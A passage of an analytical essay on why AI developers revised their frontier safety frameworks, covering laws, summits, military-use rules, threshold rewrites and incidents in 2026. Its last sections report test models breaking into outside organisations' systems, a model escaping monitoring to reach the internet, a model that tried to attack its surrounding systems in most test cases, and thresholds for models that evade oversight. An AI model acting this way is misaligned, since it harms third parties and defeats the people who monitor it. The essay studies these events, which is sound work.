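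There is only a little evidence that legal risk from SB 53 led developers to soften their safety policies. Anthropic separated its legally required rules from its voluntary ones in December 2025 and dropped the pause pledge from the voluntary rules two months later. But the separation should already have reduced the pledge's legal risk, leaving less reason to delete it. Google DeepMind first softened its policy almost eight months before SB 53 became law, so this explanation doesn't work for that change.

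### The calendar

In May 2024, the companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit in France (ETO AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The summit took place in Paris in February 2025, the same month that Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of its framework and Meta released its first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the companies with frameworks announced them that year.

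The deadline seems to have had a strong but brief effect, and most companies that missed it felt no need to catch up. In March 2025, METR listed seven signatories that had not published a framework, leaving aside IBM and Samsung, which had produced other kinds of document. In December, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six of the seven, all but Nvidia.

A deadline can explain when a company publishes a safety policy, but not why the policy gets weaker. According to Freshfields' summary, signatories to the Seoul commitments also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds, which should have encouraged stronger pledges. Yet Google DeepMind changed "would" to "may" in the version it published days before the summit.

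Regular reviews also affect when companies change their policies. Google DeepMind released the four versions of its framework roughly seven to nine months apart, which looks more like routine revision than reactions to events. OpenAI promised in April 2025 to review its framework at least once a year, but no new version followed in April 2026. SB 53 now requires a yearly review, so it will become harder to tell whether a change was prompted by the law or by a company's own schedule.

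Schedules also make sudden shocks hard to distinguish from gradual pressure. Suppose that each month competition makes a company a little less willing to pause, but the company revises its framework only every eight months. Its published rules will then change in steps. If several companies revise their rules before the same summit, their steps will coincide and look like a sudden shock, even though the pressure grew steadily. The most plausible account of February 2025 may be that the summit set the date and some longer-running pressure affected what the companies wrote.

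### Comparing companies that were exposed differently

Economists often separate possible causes by comparing those who were strongly exposed to an event with those who were not. Suppose a law pushes covered companies 2 points towards stricter rules while competition pushes every company 1 point towards looser ones. A covered company will tighten by 1, and an uncovered company will loosen by 1. Neither figure shows the law's effect, but the difference between them does, because competition affected both companies equally and cancels out:

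(2 − 1) − (0 − 1) = 2

The method, called difference-in-differences, fails if the covered company was also more exposed to competition. It is hard to apply to AI companies because the same few firms tend to be the most exposed to every kind of pressure.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU Code in 2025, while Meta refused. If the Code influenced safety policies, the signatories should have added the risks it lists sooner than Meta did. Harmful manipulation, one of those risks, partly fits this prediction. OpenAI's compliance framework and Google DeepMind's main framework now include it, while the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's testing leaves it out. Anthropic's case is less clear because the company did not list manipulation among the risks when it announced its compliance framework.

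That result rests on a single company that didn't sign, and Meta might have had its own reasons to avoid the subject. Companies also chose whether to sign, so those already willing to cover manipulation may have been more likely to sign. In December 2025, METR found no manipulation category in the public frameworks of Microsoft and Amazon, which had also signed. They may have covered it in the versions they gave to the AI Office, which outsiders can't necessarily see. The AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs the Code, so the difference in legal exposure between Meta and the signatories is smaller than it looks.

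The same comparison is more useful for pause pledges. Meta, which did not sign the Code, and the companies that did sign it all weakened their pledges, so the Code is unlikely to be the main cause.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models exceeded this threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, though other major developers would probably pass it soon. OpenAI was therefore among the developers most clearly covered by the law, yet Anthropic published its compliance framework first. Anthropic had endorsed the law and already had most of the material, so willingness to comply seems to have mattered more than how clearly the law applied. The comparison would be more informative if outsiders knew how much computing power each company had used.

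Comparing the four companies doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of depending on government contracts, because all of them have sought defence work. But Anthropic lost much of its federal business during the period. In March 2026, after it refused the Pentagon's demand, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered commanders to remove its products within 180 days. If the hope of contracts had led Anthropic to drop its pause pledge, losing them should have made the pledge easier to restore. Anthropic had not restored it by July, when the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to.

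This is only modest evidence against the political explanation, because Anthropic was suing to overturn the label and may have hoped to win the business back. The National Security Agency was also still using one of Anthropic's models.

If US politics drove companies to revise their safety frameworks, those based elsewhere should have changed theirs less than American companies did. Three of the twelve companies on METR's December list are based outside the United States: Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada. METR recorded no updates from any of them, which is consistent with this explanation. But it also recorded none from four American companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Magic. The only companies with recorded updates were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

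Whether a company is competing to build the most capable models therefore seems to predict revision better than its nationality does. This pattern fits competition as an explanation, but it fits learning equally well, because these companies also have the most dangerous models to learn from. METR's list can also miss small changes. It showed no update from Meta, despite the version 1.1 mentioned earlier.

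### Reversals on military use

Changes to rules on military use can be compared with changes to the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. If the same pressure weakened both kinds of rule, the changes should have come at similar times and in a similar order. The table uses the institute's dates for the military changes. It leaves out Meta because the institute's summary gives no more precise date for its reversal than that two-year period.

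| Date | Military use | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI removes "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses | – |
| October 2024 | OpenAI publicly embraces national security work | Anthropic broadens its competitor exception |
| November 2024 | Anthropic offers Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies with Palantir and Amazon | – |
| 4 February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to work on weapons and surveillance | Google DeepMind softens its pause pledge |
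| April 2025 | – | OpenAI adds a competitor clause |
| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's demand; OpenAI makes a deal for classified networks | Anthropic drops its pause pledge |

Google removed the weapons pledge from its AI principles on the same day that Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its framework. In a blog post, the head of Google DeepMind and a colleague explained the removal by citing a "complex geopolitical landscape" and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. The shared date is good evidence that Google was reconsidering its commitments as a whole. But Google may have timed both announcements for the summit, and the timing at one company is little evidence of why the others changed their policies.

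Anthropic's two changes came within about a month of each other, but OpenAI's were fifteen months apart. OpenAI was the first of the three to relax its military rules and the last to add a competitor clause. If a single pressure drove both kinds of change, it must have affected OpenAI's usage policy long before its safety framework. This is possible because a ban on military work turns away customers immediately, while a pause pledge doesn't restrict the developer until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it.

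The military series also began too early for the change of president to have started it. OpenAI edited its list a year before Trump took office. In October 2024, it published its national security policy on the same day the Biden White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security. Government demand for military AI evidently existed under both administrations.

Written rules can also lag behind what a company does. Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, more than two years before it removed the weapons pledge. Cloud computing isn't a weapon, so the contract didn't necessarily break the pledge, but it did bring Google closer to the military. Employee influence may also have mattered. Google adopted the pledge in 2018 after thousands of employees objected to a drone project. In 2024, it dismissed more than 50 employees after protests over a contract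 with Israel. If employees across the industry lost influence over those years, that would be another shared cause, which a search for price cuts and new laws would miss.

The two series diverged in the last week of February 2026. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge on February 24, then refused on February 26 to give up its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Two days later, OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon, and it added language against domestic surveillance after a public backlash. Anthropic faced political and commercial pressure over both the pledge and the bans, but kept only the bans. A general pressure to loosen commitments can't explain that choice unless we also consider how much Anthropic valued each one.

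## Tightenings that follow a company's own model findings

When only one company tightens its rules, it may have learned something from its own models. But companies evaluate their models constantly and can usually point to some finding, so this explanation needs a demanding test.

### A four-part test

A tightening is good evidence of firm-specific learning if it meets four conditions:

1. The company made a finding about its own model before it decided to change the rule.
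2. The change concerns the same risk as the finding.
3. The size of the change fits the finding.
4. Rivals that had no such finding did not make a similar change.

A response can fail the third condition by being too small or too large. If a model gives unexpectedly good advice on growing a pathogen, stronger filters on biology questions are a proportionate response. A promise of further research would be too small. A rewrite of the whole framework would be too large and would suggest that the company also had other reasons.

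The fourth condition makes an exception for a rival that discovers the same thing in its own model. The leading companies' models often reach similar abilities within months of one another, so several companies can learn the same lesson separately at about the same time. This would look like a common shock to someone comparing only the dates of their policy changes.

A company may instead decide to change a rule for legal or commercial reasons, then look through its test results for one that supports the decision. Suppose it runs 20 independent tests a year and each has a 10% chance of an alarming result. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so the company will usually have something to cite. If only five of the tests concern the risk that the new rule covers, the chance falls to about 41%. If only one of those five took place in the three months before the change, it falls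 to 10%. Counting only recent tests of the same risk therefore removes most coincidences, although a company can still choose when to run a test.

It also helps if an outsider recorded the finding before the company announced its decision, or if the company routinely publishes results that lead to no change. In either case, the company had less freedom to pick a convenient finding.

The table applies the test to seven cases.

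| Case | Finding | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections | Applied them | Strong link, but no rule change |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent might give dangerous help with biology | Rated it High and added safeguards | Strong link, but no rule change |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Research on how AI manipulates people | New threshold for manipulation | Weak, because no model result is cited and EU duties had just begun |
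| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | None cited | New tracked capability levels | Fails the first condition |
| Meta, April 2026 | Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to escape control | New section on loss of control | Fails, because the finding was reassuring |
| Anthropic, April to July 2026 | None cited, though its models were near a threshold | Reworded two thresholds | Not clearly a tightening |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | AI was speeding up its research | Declared a threshold met | Strong link, but no rule change |

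### Findings that triggered existing rules

In all the clearest cases of a finding leading to a response, the company was applying an existing rule. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. These include filters on dangerous requests, payments to outsiders who find ways around those filters, and tighter security. According to its policy's change log, Anthropic had required itself since October 2024 to make a positive case that each model was far enough from its thresholds, so an inconclusive test result was enough to trigger the protections.

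OpenAI took a similar step two months later, in July 2025, when it gave its first High rating in biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. It too described the step as a precaution. OpenAI had narrowed the biology threshold that April to cover only help with known threats, but it still rated the agent High.

Each company had written down its response before it knew the result, which makes it less likely that either looked for a finding to justify a plan. The two-month gap between the tightenings also doesn't suggest imitation, because each company was applying its own rules to its own model.

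These cases help explain why the record of revisions contains few clear examples of firm-specific learning. When a framework works as intended, an alarming result triggers a safeguard, and the company doesn't have to change the text. It needs to rewrite its rules mainly when a finding concerns a risk the framework left out, or shows that a threshold or safeguard was badly chosen. Looking only at revisions would therefore miss much of what companies learn.

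### New rules without an alarming finding

Meta published its April 2026 framework, which added a section on loss of control, alongside a model called Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reports that the company tested Muse Spark for this danger and found that the model lacked the autonomy needed for loss of control.

That finding can't have alarmed Meta into adding the section. Meta gives the more general reason that it wants to know how models behave with greater autonomy as they become more advanced. This is sensible, since a company that waited for an alarming result before writing a rule would act too late. But any developer could have reasoned the same way. Google DeepMind had already extended its rules on misaligned models in September 2025, and Californian law and the EU Code of Practice both cover loss of control. Law, imitation or shared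 learning would explain Meta's new section at least as well as anything the company found in Muse Spark.

The tracked capability levels that Google DeepMind added in April 2026 are even less connected to a particular finding. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which the company updated at the time, gives their purpose as noticing less extreme risks sooner. The new level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fits that purpose because it covers models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm".

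The other new level may not be a tightening. It applies when a model's "instrumental reasoning abilities" give it enough awareness of its situation, and enough skill at avoiding basic oversight, that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Flynn and colleagues report that an earlier version of the framework had critical levels for instrumental reasoning. The tracked level is therefore probably one of those under a new name.

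The name matters because, under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model at a critical level needs a safety case, a detailed argument that its risks are acceptable, before release. A model at the tracked level needs only periodic assessments of the remaining risk. If Google's models were close to the old critical level in early 2026, the company may have weakened a requirement shortly before it would have applied. If they were far from it, the change looks more like an administrative one. The models' scores against the old levels would help to settle this.

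### When a company rewrites a threshold its models are nearing

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research four times since adding it in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into one level for automating entry-level research and another for dramatically accelerating progress. It changed the threshold again in the February 2026 rewrite, then revised how to measure it in April and on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models may already have crossed it on 15 July.

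People often discover that a threshold is poorly defined only when they try to apply it, and they try hardest when a model is close to reaching it. A company that wanted to avoid its own threshold would also rewrite it then. The timing alone therefore can't show whether Anthropic was improving its measurement or avoiding the threshold.

In July, Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be crossed if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. This could happen if other sources of progress were declining. The threshold requires actual progress to be double both the rate expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate ever observed without that help.

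Suppose the fastest such rate was 10 points a year on some scale of ability:

| Situation | Expected without AI's help | Actual progress | Double the expected rate? | Double the fastest past rate? | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other sources of progress hold steady | 10 | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other sources of progress halve | 5 | 10 | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic excludes the second situation because progress might continue at the same pace, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. This reasoning is coherent, but a critic could reply that a company whose AI accounts for half its progress needs to watch that AI closely even if overall progress isn't accelerating. The July revision therefore settled a doubtful case in favor of the less demanding reading, and a coder would have some reason to record it as a loosening.

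But the revision excluded a situation that Anthropic doesn't seem to have been in. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Overall progress was speeding up, as in the table's first row. A company trying to escape its threshold would more likely have excluded the situation it was in.

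Anthropic can also make the threshold harder to reach without changing the policy's wording. Zinner reports that in August the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused its speedup in 2025, although it thought AI had since become a key reason the faster pace continued. If the 2025 pace counts as achieved without much help from AI, and lasted for the three model generations the policy requires, it raises the fastest past rate. In the example, raising that rate from 10 to 15 would raise the threshold from 20 to 30. Anthropic may be right about 2025, but its interpretation of past progress partly determines whether it has crossed the threshold.

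The choice of measure matters just as much. Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. The estimates came from interviews and informal polls, and people may well overestimate how much AI helps them. Even so, a threshold of doubled productivity would probably have been crossed much earlier than one of doubled progress. According to the policy, doubling the work that goes into research doesn't necessarily double the results.

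Anthropic's public August report put the speedup below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

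The difference between the two versions is stronger evidence that Anthropic shifted its standard than the July wording is. Readers of the public report learned which side of the line Anthropic had placed itself on, but not how close the decision was. Comparing versions of the policy would not reveal this, because any leniency was in how Anthropic presented the evidence.

There is more reason for suspicion if a company keeps finding that its newest model falls just short of a threshold it recently rewrote. Anthropic instead declared its threshold met, and Zinner traced the steps through the company's filings with the US securities regulator. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared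 the threshold met, based largely on expected future models.

The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. This is stricter than waiting for proof, because the research behind a faster trend has already happened by the time test scores show it.

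The November declaration is the best evidence that Anthropic had not rewritten the threshold to avoid it. But outside pressure could also explain the declaration's timing. METR published its two reports on 5 November, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold already looked crossed, in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It would have become awkward for Anthropic to keep denying that the threshold had been crossed.

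Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the filing containing the declaration also set the price range at $70 to $78 a share. A company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits, so securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to disclose the matter before trading began on 19 November. This may explain the timing of the disclosure but not the judgement behind it.

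Anthropic also seems to have been planning some response before it made the declaration. In a 5 November post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised new safety measures and a report on where the company stood against its policy. He added that Anthropic had begun working with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. If the company later writes new restrictions into its policy, such as Amodei's 14-day wait, it could truthfully cite the declaration as the reason even though it had started planning beforehand. But Anthropic had data showing acceleration by August, so those plans may have been a response to a finding.

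Outsiders can't check the forecasts behind the declaration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers speed up. This case is still stronger than the others because METR, an independent organisation, examined the finding before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

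A company's admission that its model has crossed a threshold is more convincing when it has serious consequences for the company. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, reaching a higher threshold could have forced a pause. The current policy instead lists measures such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of AI development, which the company searches with AI for suspicious behaviour by people and models. These measures require real work, but none requires Anthropic to pause.

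Because the declaration rested on future models, it's unclear whether it triggers the policy's conditional promises to delay, and Zinner notes that the company was still "evaluating the implications". Anthropic had made the threshold less burdensome to reach in February 2026, nine months before declaring it met. An observer who studied only the threshold's definition would miss that change.

#### Weapons and security

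Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, saying the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". A model now reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the project would otherwise need. The weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

In March 2025, Anthropic set a related threshold for models that could substantially help weapons programmes run by moderately resourced states. The 2026 test is harder to meet in one respect, because replacing a scarce expert is more demanding than giving substantial help, but easier in another, because the team no longer has to belong to a state. Anthropic also rewrote the whole policy between those dates, so not all of the difference comes from the May revision. The direction of that revision is therefore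 best recorded as "unclear". Anthropic cited no test result, so nothing links the change to a finding.

The suspicion that Anthropic relaxed a standard to make it easier to meet is stronger for a security rule it changed on 14 May 2025. The ASL-3 standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people Anthropic had to guard against. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, then applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time later that month.

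Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people gaining unrestricted access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. This may be correct, but it doesn't depend on anything Anthropic learned from Claude Opus 4. The company could have made the same argument when it revised the standard in October 2024, so the argument doesn't explain why the change came when it did. The approaching duty does explain the timing, although preparing to comply may also have led Anthropic to look closely at the rule.

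#### How precision affects the comparison

Google DeepMind has a similar threshold for AI research, but changes to it are much harder to detect. A model reaches it if its use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google gives no number and doesn't specify the historical period, so it can decide what "substantially" means without publishing a revision. Anthropic's repeated rewording is visible partly because its definition is precise enough to need correcting. A comparison that treated every rewording as suspicious would make the more precise company look worse.

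One useful idea from Google is a set of rules for adjusting its alert thresholds, which are set so that a model reaches them before it reaches a critical level. Google may adjust an alert threshold if a model reaches it while still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, or if rapid progress has made the safety margin too small. Announcing in advance when a threshold may change makes a later change less suspicious, particularly if the rules allow changes in both directions. Google's rules would be more convincing if it also promised to publish each adjustment.

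### Why OpenAI and Google DeepMind diverged on manipulation

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A single pressure acting equally on both companies can't explain why they moved in opposite directions on such closely related risks. If each was learning from its own models, OpenAI's test results should have been reassuring and Google DeepMind's worrying.

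Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind cited a finding about its own models as the reason for its decision on persuasion or manipulation. OpenAI's decision that persuasion wasn't a severe harm was a judgement about what belongs in its framework. Flynn and colleagues write that Google DeepMind's threshold builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. That research may have influenced the decision, but they don't report that a Google model had proved dangerously manipulative. Research on generative AI in general could also have persuaded other companies, so it is at most weak evidence of firm-specific learning.

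The two companies also measured different things. OpenAI's old category concerned the ability to change people's beliefs. Google DeepMind's threshold requires a model to change both beliefs and behaviour, systematically and in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". A very persuasive model could have reached OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. The companies could therefore both have believed that persuasion alone isn't a severe risk, even though OpenAI dropped the subject and Google DeepMind wrote a narrower rule.

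Later documents from Google and OpenAI suggest that the two companies didn't disagree much about the evidence. Google labels its threshold "exploratory", calls the research "nascent" and warns that its assessment may change substantially. OpenAI was equally tentative when it returned to the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework. Google also argued that costly security was hard to justify because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

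European law explains the sequence better than differences in the companies' findings do. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both signed the EU Code, which required them to assess manipulation. Google DeepMind covered it in its main framework, while OpenAI covered it in a separate document for regulators. On this account, much of the contrast comes from where each company chose to address the same legal requirement. Even if the law influenced when Google DeepMind set its threshold, the company's research could still have shaped the threshold's content.

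The law doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion, because those duties began four months later. Running the same manipulation test on both companies' models from early 2025 would help explain why their policies differed. If Google's models were much more manipulative, differences in what the companies found in their own models could plausibly explain it. If the scores were similar, the companies probably disagreed about whether a safety framework should include a risk that nobody yet knew how to measure.

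## The 2026 incidents as a test across companies

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that models under test had reached outside organisations' systems without authorisation. The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. These incidents are a better test of why companies change their safety practices than most recorded policy revisions, because outsiders know roughly what each company found and when. The findings were similar but differed in severity, and all became public within about two months. Competition continued throughout, so reduced commercial pressure can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic became more careful.

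If each company learned from its own incident, the company with the worst incident should have changed the most. If the companies learned from one another, even a company with a mild incident should have tightened its practices. If outside pressure caused the changes, they should have followed press reports, investigations and lawsuits.

### What each company did

| Company | When it knew | When it disclosed | Change in practice | Change in framework |
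|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mid-July | July, after Hugging Face reported the intrusion on the 16th | Paused some training, isolated its test environments and expanded monitoring | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, with no new version by late November |
| Anthropic | By 30 July | 30 July | Paused outside cyber evaluations and some training, then added safeguards | None apparent by mid-November |
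| Meta | Probably late July | By 19 August | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google | July | 18 September, after a press report | Worked with its testing partner on the partner's procedures | Unclear |

The date for OpenAI is an estimate based on two reports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators traced the activity to 9–13 July, and Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that OpenAI took about a week to detect it. Meta may have acted even though its row is marked "Unclear", so its case can't count for or against any of the three explanations.

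CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted internal ones. In its post of 31 August, Anthropic also reported pausing some of its higher-risk training. It moved about 150 product engineers to security work and built a system that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. It will also require outside testers to cut off internet access and monitor their tests continuously, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

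Two other Anthropic measures could easily be mistaken for responses to the incidents. The company delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said it had decided this independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that cites TechCrunch. In October, Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. It had set that goal in February, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

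Google initially saw no need to tell the public about its incidents, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google argued that its safety measures had worked, because Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real. By then, the model had already entered their systems. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Google made sure the three companies knew about the incidents, and that it worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures.

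### Separating OpenAI's two findings

OpenAI's response is harder to interpret because the company made two worrying findings within weeks. The first was the Hugging Face incident, and the second concerned Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold.

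The table matches OpenAI's main measures to the findings that best explain them. Several involve reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model tries things and gets rewards for good results.

| Measure | Date | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Immediately after the incident | Hugging Face |
| Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Hugging Face |
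| Required monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations | By 18 August | Hugging Face |
| Extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools | 7 August | Astra |
| Held back its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Halted training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | A second, smaller incident |

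The Astra measures mostly applied existing rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its work on the model because its existing framework required it. The measures that followed the Hugging Face incident went further. Previously, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

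OpenAI slowed work on Astra from 7 August but let some training continue under stricter security. It later announced in a single post that it had rated Astra Critical and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never had to halt development of a model it had formally rated Critical, as it had pledged to do if such a model was inadequately protected. A critic could suspect that the company waited to confirm the rating until it was ready to release the model. But OpenAI had slowed work more than three weeks before the rating, when it could easily have waited for more evidence.

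OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", which is an overstatement. If the monitored work used 40% of OpenAI's computing power, the monitoring would add about 8% of the total. That is still a lot for a company in a close race, and OpenAI says that the new security standards also caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

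### Did the response match the company's own incident?

Leaving Meta aside, the companies with more serious incidents made larger changes. OpenAI had the most serious incident and made the largest known changes. Anthropic, whose models accessed three organisations' systems, made smaller but still costly changes. Gemini also entered three companies' systems but stopped by itself, and the testing partner made most of the changes that Adkins described. Firm-specific learning predicts this pattern, but there are only six ways to rank three companies, so a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six.

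The content of OpenAI's changes is stronger evidence. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for that kind of work. By the earlier four-part test, the response closely matches the finding, but the condition about rivals without a similar finding can't apply because all four companies had one.

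OpenAI also designed a new evaluation based on the incident. It used the hardest tasks from the test its agents had been running, and checked whether a model would try to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried in 56% of cases without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI had a commercial interest in publishing a result that favoured Astra, its next product. But the evaluation's design came directly from the company's own failure, which is a closer link to the incident than timing alone.

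The incident of 20 September fits less well, because OpenAI responded more broadly than in July even though the incident was much less harmful than breaking into another company. A research model in training had gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the safety account that OpenAI published on 18 November.

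If OpenAI had responded only to the harm done, its September response should have been smaller. Learning could still explain the larger response, because OpenAI had just strengthened its isolation and now knew the repairs were incomplete. But the company was also under much closer public scrutiny by then.

A later change again matched a specific weakness. California alleges that OpenAI detected the problem within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, any research task in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. No court has tested the allegation, but if it is true, OpenAI fixed the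 part of its process that had failed.

### What the companies learned from one another

The four companies' findings were not independent. Irregular, an AI security company, ran the tests in which Gemini entered real companies' systems, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Irregular was also involved in incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Irregular linked the Gemini incidents to the same testing problems that had affected the other companies' models, according to Bangla Mirror's *Gemini hacks 3 company's system during cybersecurity test* (2026). Irregular said it told all the relevant developers in late July. Because one contractor's mistakes affected all four companies, their disclosures are much weaker evidence of a widespread problem than four separate discoveries would be.

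Some of the evidence came from sources other than Irregular. The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own test environment, so Irregular's link to OpenAI may concern a different incident. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a contractor's misconfiguration can't explain the result.

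The shared contractor makes the models' behaviour a little easier to compare. If several models faced similar faults in their tests, differences in their behaviour are more likely to come from the models themselves. Google said that Gemini stopped, so its incidents were not a case of misalignment. Anthropic concluded that its incidents reflected poor operational security and two alignment problems, which it described as "motivated reasoning, and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Both companies could be right about their own models, although Google's conclusion also meant it had less to fix.

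Anthropic had not always taken that view. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from that claim. Anthropic's own review, the institute's report and public criticism could each have led the company to change its position.

The clearest evidence of shared learning is that Anthropic, according to ITPro, said it strengthened its test environments because of its own evidence and evidence that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had also disclosed its incident before Anthropic announced its own, and that disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to search its records.

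Google is a possible counterexample. By August, it could have learned from OpenAI's and Anthropic's experience as well as its own, but the only changes it described publicly in September involved its testing partner. It may have tightened its own practices without announcing it. A cleaner test of shared learning would look at a developer that changed its practices even though its own models had caused no incident, but none of these four companies qualifies.

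### Press, investigations and lawsuits

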